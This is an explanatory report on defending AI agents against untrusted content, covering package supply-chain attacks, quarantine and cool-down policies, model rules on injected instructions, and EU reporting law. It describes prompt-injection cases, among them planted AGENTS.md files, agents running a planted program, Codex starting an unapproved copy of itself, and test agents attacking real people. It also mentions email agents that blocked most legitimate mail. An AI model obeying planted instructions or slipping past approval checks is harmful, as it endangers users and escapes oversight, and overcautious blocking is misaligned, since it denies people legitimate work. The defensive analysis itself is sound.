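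An outside researcher noticed the attack within 26 minutes, and npm removed the packages that evening, so a short delay before installing new releases would have helped more than checking signatures. Some companies were still affected, including Grafana Labs, whose *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the damage was limited to its GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

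A similar attack hit AsyncAPI, another software project, in July. White Cloud Security's *AsyncAPI CI/CD Compromise* describes how an attacker got code into the project's repository. The project's release system then signed and published the malware as it would any other release.

An attestation also does not show that a package's owner is honest. Someone who registers an invented package name can build malware from their own repository and get a valid attestation for it. An agent should tell its user that a package "was built from TanStack's repository" and avoid calling it "verified", which many people would take to mean safe. It should also record the exact version it installed, so the company can find every affected project later.

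### Signed images and documents

C2PA, a standard developed by a group of technology and media companies, does something similar for images, video, audio and documents. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of who or what made the file and how it was edited. The signature shows who signed the record and whether anyone has changed the file since.

A signed record of where content came from does not show that the content is true. A genuine camera can photograph a staged scene, and a fraudulent supplier can sign its own price list. A missing record is only weak evidence of forgery, because screenshots do not keep the record and many websites remove it when they process an image. An agent that crops a product photo for a report should keep the existing record and add its own edit. It should not describe a signed photo as proof that the product exists.

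### Will anyone read the labels?

The main objection is that people ignore such information. Most HAT-Lab participants who got a single notice at the start did not remember seeing it. People could easily stop noticing a small source label under every paragraph. The label could even make a bad link more convincing, because an answer with sources looks well researched and an attacker can choose an address that resembles the supplier's.

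This is a good argument against relying on labels alone, but much of the value of labels does not depend on the reader. A mail system can hold back a file labeled as coming from an unknown website, and another agent can refuse to run a script labeled with a low trust level. If supplier B's website turns out to be malicious, the company can use the records to find every summary, spreadsheet and script that drew on it and warn the people who received them.

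The employee should see a label when they have a decision to make, and the label should give them something to compare. For example, "Not the address your company has on file" is more useful than the address alone. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing trust labels and the origin of data in approval prompts because attackers cannot alter the labels, but the paper leaves the design to later work. The labels need careful wording, since an attacker may control other text in the same prompt.

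### What do published rules require?

AI companies' published rules deal mostly with instructions in untrusted content and much less with telling users where information came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Web pages, files and other tool results have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives it to them.

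An update that October made this less strict. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, models may sometimes treat a relevant tool result as having implicit authority if that fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. This is practical because a user who asks an agent to set up a project usually wants it to follow the project's instructions, but an attacker can exploit the same kind of trust by planting an AGENTS.md file.

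When an instruction's source is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to ask before doing anything with serious consequences. In one of its examples, a user pastes in an article that ends with a request to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward them. The model should write the summary the user asked for, point out the odd request and ask whether it came from the user. This follows the rule that requests should be attributed to their real author.

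In another example, a model researching a tax credit finds a page recommending a website that asks for the user's social security number. The model should not visit the site or pass it on, and should direct the user to official sources instead. OpenAI also wants agents to record the limits of their task, such as which tools they may use and how much they may spend, but that record does not cover where an agent's facts came from.

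OpenAI has since updated the Model Spec several times. On 29 October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this version also has an updated chain of command. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers it "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one, so the approach to untrusted content has probably not changed much.

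Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement than on detailed rules. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, businesses that build products with it, and users, but it should treat instructions in emails, documents and search results as information. Anthropic leaves some specifics, including how Claude works with tools, to additional guidelines.

Training can help models follow such rules. OpenAI found that teaching models to rank instructions by trust level made them more resistant to injections in tool results. But OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 document that its models did not yet fully meet the Model Spec. In the Friendly Fire demonstration, agents from both companies ran a planted program.

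OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for agentic applications includes attackers exploiting people's trust in agents, along with hijacked goals and compromised supply chains. The list is voluntary guidance for developers. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for public comments on how to secure agents, but this request does not require agents to record or disclose anything.

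## What should an agent hold back, and who should release it?

An agent should hold back anything that can run, anything that asks for a password or payment, and any file or link it is about to send outside the company, until a check outside its control has passed it. Waiting is often a very effective check. A one-day delay would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious package releases that attackers published with stolen credentials. The agent can put an item on hold, but someone or something else should release it, usually a separate checker or the employer, and only sometimes the user.

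### Six steps from receipt to release

Quarantine has six steps:

1. Receive: the software around the agent saves the item with its source, the time and a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. Isolate: the software puts the item where it cannot reach company files or passwords, such as a temporary remote machine. A folder that syncs to employees' computers is the wrong place.
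3. Inspect: a checker looks for the harm that this kind of item could do.
4. Convert or reject: the checker makes a safer version or refuses the item.
5. Release: a person or program with the authority to do so passes the item on, after confirming that the fingerprint still matches the version that passed the check.
6. Record: the software stores who released the item, on what evidence and to whom, so the company can recall it later.

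An agent that held back everything would be useless. The employee comparing packaging suppliers can see the prices immediately, because reading a number doesn't run any code. The other items should be held until there is evidence that they are safe.

| Item | What happens in quarantine | Evidence needed for release |
|---|---|---|
| Notice about a new document viewer | The agent attributes the notice to supplier B, and the software blocks the download | The supplier confirms it through a contact the company already had |
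| Link to the supplier's portal | The software compares the address with the company's list | The address is on the list, or the supplier confirms it |
| Suppliers' workbooks | The software copies the values into a new file and keeps the originals isolated | The new file has no macros or outside connections, and the prices match |
| Exchange-rate script | It runs on a temporary machine with copies of the price files | It contacts only the expected service and changes only the expected files, and the colleague in IT has read it |
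| Package that the script needs | The software looks it up in the registry and on the company's approved list | It belongs to the intended project, and the exact version has passed its waiting period without a malware report |

Supplier B is new, so the company may have no earlier contact to ask. Somebody then has to find a phone number from a source other than the website, such as an official business register. Until that happens, the employee can still compare the published prices without logging in.

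### What can each tool catch?

A sandbox limits which files and systems a program can reach, but it does not stop an agent inside it from contacting people outside. In AISI's July test, no agent tried to break out of the sandbox, but malicious code and messages reached real people.

Security products can also open a suspicious file on a disposable machine and watch what it does. If a price list starts another program or contacts an unknown server, the checker has good reason to reject it. A run with no suspicious behavior is weaker evidence that the file is safe, as the 60-second tests of suspicious skills showed.

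File rebuilding software copies only the permitted parts of a document, such as text, numbers and simple formatting, into a new file, without trying to recognise malware. This suits price lists, but it also removes macros that a finance department may need and breaks any digital signature on the original. It can't remove false information, such as a wrong bank account number, because that is ordinary text.

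Some companies check links when someone clicks them, by sending the browser through a checking service first. This helps if an attacker registers an address after the agent has tested it. It fails against sites that show harmless content to checkers. Some services also replace the link with their own address, which hides the destination from a careful reader. Click-time checks don't cover an address inside a script, because nobody clicks on it.

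An approved package list is more useful against invented names. If the agent can install only from a company's own reviewed packages, a hallucinated name produces a "not found" error even if an attacker has registered it publicly. The list should also cover repositories and skills, since Spira and colleagues got agents to fetch fake versions of both. Somebody has to maintain the list, and the company also has to block the public registries. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* warns that an agent may download from a public registry even if the company normally uses a private copy.

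Version 12 of npm, the JavaScript package installer, no longer runs a package's installation scripts unless the project allows them, as The Hacker News' *npm 12 disables install scripts* (2026) reports. GitHub, which owns npm, made the change because attackers often use these scripts to start malware. The block also covers scripts that npm used to run implicitly to compile code, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026).

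*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) gives an idea of how many attacks such a block might affect, although it studied Python packages, which npm's change does not cover. It reports that 94.4% of the malicious packages its detector found on PyPI attacked during installation, and another 4.2% when a program loaded them. Attackers can move their code from installation to loading, and they would lose little by doing so against a coding agent, which usually runs a package soon after installing it. An agent that can edit the project's settings might also allow the blocked script, simply to fix a failed installation.

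### What should an agent be allowed to send?

An agent's outgoing messages, posts and uploads need a quarantine too. AISI did not expect its test agents to use their internet access against people and had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. Its security team noticed the attack on the software project only because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of noticing.

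AISI now plans to limit which sites agents can reach in these tests, require a reason for granting internet access, and monitor agents while they work.

An office agent needs less access than an agent in a hacking test. The purchasing agent can read public websites but has no reason to create accounts, publish packages or upload files to a transfer service, so the company can block all three. It could send plain text to colleagues freely, but a checker would hold any message that contains a file, a script or a new link. Emails to outsiders could stay in the drafts folder until the employee sends them.

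This would slow a worm as well as protect individual recipients. But plain text can also carry an attacker's instructions, so a rule that holds only attachments and links would miss some worms. And if the checker asks the employee about every routine message, the employee will soon approve them by habit.

The blog post *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* describes a stricter arrangement for Soapstones, a shared store of instructions that agents write for one another. A moderator checks each upload for attacks, and the agent's owner also has to approve it, partly because an agent might accidentally publish a password or key. Two reviews make sense for a public store, where one bad file can reach many agents, but would be excessive for an email to a colleague.

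### How long should a new release wait?

A cool-down period, or minimum age for new releases, is useful because public registries distribute a release within seconds, and automated tools can install it almost as fast.

On 31 March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of axios, an npm package with over 100 million downloads a week. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked passwords and keys, saw an update bot add a malicious version to a public project five minutes later. At least 895 public repositories upgraded to a malicious version, and bots merged 50 of these changes without human involvement. npm removed the malicious versions within three hours, but the attack still affected Google Cloud customers in at least 15 industries.

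Cool-down settings have spread quickly since then, but some programming languages still lack them. The details below come mainly from *package managers need to cool down* (2026), which its author has kept up to date.

| Language | Support for cool-downs |
|---|---|
| JavaScript | pnpm and Yarn since September 2025, Bun since October 2025, npm since February 2026; also Deno |
| Python | uv since December 2025; also pip and Poetry |
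| Ruby | Bundler since June 2026 |
| Elixir | Hex |
| Rust | Cargo, in its experimental version only |
| Go, PHP, Dart | Under discussion |
| Java, Swift | No discussion found |

People rarely turn on cool-downs themselves. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects (9%) adopted one during the first ten months in which Dependabot, GitHub's bot for proposing updates, offered them. The most common length was seven days. In July 2026, GitHub made three days the default (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

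A cool-down can fail silently even after someone has turned it on. Tanaka and colleagues found a project whose owner had mistyped the setting's name, so the cool-down never took effect. *Package manager trends* (2026) reports that an old version of pnpm ignored its cool-down during an attack on the JavaScript tool Nx. New versions of npm and pnpm report an error if they do not recognise a setting.

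If a company sets a cool-down only for uv, an agent may bypass it by using pip. GitGuardian therefore recommends setting a cool-down in every installer on the computer, including those nobody uses. This makes an accidental bypass less likely, but an agent can still override the setting.

### What would one, three or seven days have avoided?

Registries remove malicious versions of popular packages quickly. According to PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM and telnyx (2026), PyPI quarantined the malicious litellm releases 2 hours 32 minutes after upload, and the malware in telnyx, another Python package, after 3 hours 42 minutes. The report counts more than 119,000 downloads of the litellm malware, while FutureSearch's count of 47,000 covered only 46 minutes.

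Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which somebody used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The attackers published 41 such releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The share that a delay would have avoided is:

*malicious releases removed before the delay ended ÷ all malicious releases*

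| Delay | Releases kept out | Share | Attacks avoided completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 36 of 41 | 88% | 10 of 12 |
| Three days | 40 of 41 | 98% | 11 of 12 |
| Seven days | 40 of 41 | 98% | 11 of 12 |

Santos-Grueiro gives the release counts for one and seven days. The three-day figure follows from the longest known time online, 2.5 days. One release has no known removal time and counts as a failure in every row.

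In this sample, waiting seven days has no advantage over waiting three. Other reviews include slower attacks. The security engineer William Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have missed the other two. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says a cooldown could have filtered out most malicious releases in 21 well-known incidents, but gives no exact share.

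These figures all exclude undiscovered attacks and assume a strict delay. Since version 11, pnpm has had a one-day cool-down by default, but it will install a younger release if no older one fits. GitHub points out that a cool-down also does little against a backdoor that stays dormant.

Cool-downs are much less reliable for packages that were malicious from the start, such as one registered under a name that a model invented. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that the malicious packages it studied, published between 2015 and 2019, were available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them. The median was 67 days, so a seven-day wait would have missed more than half. Detection has probably improved since then, but the PromptMink package still lasted almost five months. An attacker can also register a name and wait until the package looks established. An agent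 should therefore use a cool-down for updates to packages the company already trusts, and ask for a review before adding a new one.

Attackers can also try to give new code an old date. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old. But for GitHub Actions, the add-ons that automate building and testing, Dependabot uses the date of the underlying code change, not the release date. Code written 100 days ago and released yesterday would pass a seven-day cool-down. In *Dependency cooldowns*, Schneider (2026) advises pinning such add-ons to an exact version of the code that nobody can change.

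### What does waiting cost?

A seven-day delay is "zero-cost", as Schneider calls it, only if none of the delayed releases fixes a security flaw that attackers are already using. Most tools therefore make an exception. Dependabot and Renovate, another update bot, skip the wait for security updates, and Hex lifts it when a warning exists for the version a project already uses. These exceptions depend on somebody having published a warning, so if a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it, the fix waits like any other release.

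A three-day cool-down is short compared with how long many projects already take to respond to a known flaw. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined Java projects that depend on packages with known flaws. In the largest group, 445 cases, a median of 105 days passed between publication of the flaw and the project's first proposed change or report about it. For most projects, a cool-down with an exception for security fixes would add little to that delay. The wait matters more to a company that normally installs fixes on the first day, and that company needs a quick way to override it.

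Checks on a package's origin can also block urgent fixes. pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one, such as a missing attestation. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, the rule refused 17 of the 41 malicious releases, including all five that a one-day wait would have let through, so the two defences together would have stopped all 41. But the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding evidence of their own.

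The rule also blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. One security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of the 16 failures. At least 994 public projects have made an exception for that fix. An agent hitting the same error might make a broader exception than it needed, and exempting a whole package removes the protection from every later release.

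*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects to cool-downs on moral grounds, arguing that people who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers and that the system would break down if everybody waited. The litellm attack partly supports this. FutureSearch found the malware because an employee's computer froze, and PyPI received 13 reports from users. If nobody had installed it, those people would have had nothing to report.

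But automated scanners and researchers can examine a release without becoming victims. PyPI quarantined telnyx automatically because trusted reporters had flagged the package. Waiting gives scanners more time even if nobody installs the release. If everyone waited, attacks that scanners miss might take longer to discover, so a delay may work less well as a universal rule than it does for a minority.

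The post proposes instead that the registry hold every release for a few days before distributing it. Debian, a version of Linux, already makes new packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version. A registry could use the time to scan each release, let volunteers test it and notify the project's maintainers, who would know if they had not made it. The delay would also protect people who have never heard of cool-downs. The registry would have to notify every maintainer, because a notice sent only to the hijacked account could go to the attacker. The axios attacker had changed the email address on the account they took over.

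### Who should release it?

The agent has access to the task and all the content, so it should be able to stop an item. It should not be able to release an item that another check has held, because the text that deceived it may also contain instructions to release the item. Codex, for example, started a second copy of itself that ran without approval requests after reading a planted file. Letting agents stop items can also block legitimate content. In Litvak's tests, cautious email agents blocked more than half of legitimate mail.

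A separate checker is harder for an attacker to influence, unless it is another language model that reads the same text and has the same weaknesses. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* recommends placing a checker between the public registries and a company's computers to hold suspicious releases and let them through automatically once it judges them safe. Sonatype sells such a product, but it is right that cool-downs provide time without establishing that a release can be trusted.

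For packages, false alarms seem manageable. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector that monitored 1,596 packages in use at a multinational software company for 37 days. It raised an average of 1.24 false alarms a day, which a security team would need only a few minutes to review. Links are harder to screen because agents handle far more of them and false alarms can far outnumber correct ones.

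The user knows things that a scanner cannot detect, such as whether they expected a document from this supplier or wanted the comparison to go to the finance department. But they usually cannot tell whether a macro is malicious, so a checker should ask them about their intentions and leave technical questions to others.

The employer can set the same rules for every agent, maintain the lists of portals and packages, and recall a bad file from everyone who received it. It is also well placed to weigh delay against risk, because it bears the consequences of both. But central approval can be slow, employees may work around it, and a small company may have nobody to do the job. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd said in TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained* that almost no organisation has clearly decided who is accountable for a machine's suggestion.

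A registry or store can protect all its customers with one decision. In a second trial, the detector from *One Detector Fits All* examined 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. With a stricter threshold, it averaged 2.48 malicious packages and two false alarms a day, so more than half of its alerts were correct. npm has started scanning packages at publication, according to *package manager trends*.

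npm also lets projects hold a new release until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. Registries can go further and refuse any upload that relies on a publishing token alone. Santos-Grueiro calculates that this would have stopped 20 of the 41 malicious releases, but none of the 21 from attackers who had taken over a maintainer's whole account.

The main argument against giving registries the final decision is that one mistake can affect thousands of companies. A false alarm can delay an important fix for all of them, and a missed attack reaches them with the registry's apparent approval. Registries also handle only packages, so they cannot judge a supplier's login link or a workbook.

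In the supplier example, the registry would scan and delay the package, and the employer would decide which portals and packages to allow. A checker would rebuild the workbook without asking anyone. The colleague in IT would release the script, because they can read it and are responsible for the server. The employee would decide only whether the comparison should go to finance. Each of them needs a quick way to override a mistaken hold, with a record of who used it and why.

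### What does the law require?

The law covers the reporting of security incidents in more detail than who should prevent them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, has required incident reporting since 11 September 2026, according to TechTarget. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report severe incidents that affect a product's security and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from December 2027.

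A coding agent that people install on their computers is software, so its manufacturer would probably have to report an actively exploited flaw that lets attackers run commands through it. An agent that runs only on the provider's servers may fall outside the Act unless it is part of a product.

The Act has no specific rule for agents that merely relay content. If an agent finds a fake supplier portal through an ordinary search and recommends it, there may be no flaw in the product to report, even if an employee loses a password. Hidden instructions that reliably make the agent give out the attacker's link are more likely to count as exploiting a flaw. A manufacturer could still argue that the agent was working as designed, and Forever Security made that argument about agents that obey instruction files.

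This reporting duty applies to the agent's manufacturer, not to a company that only uses the agent. But if the stolen password exposes personal data, the company may have to report the breach under EU data protection law, whether a person or an agent supplied the link.
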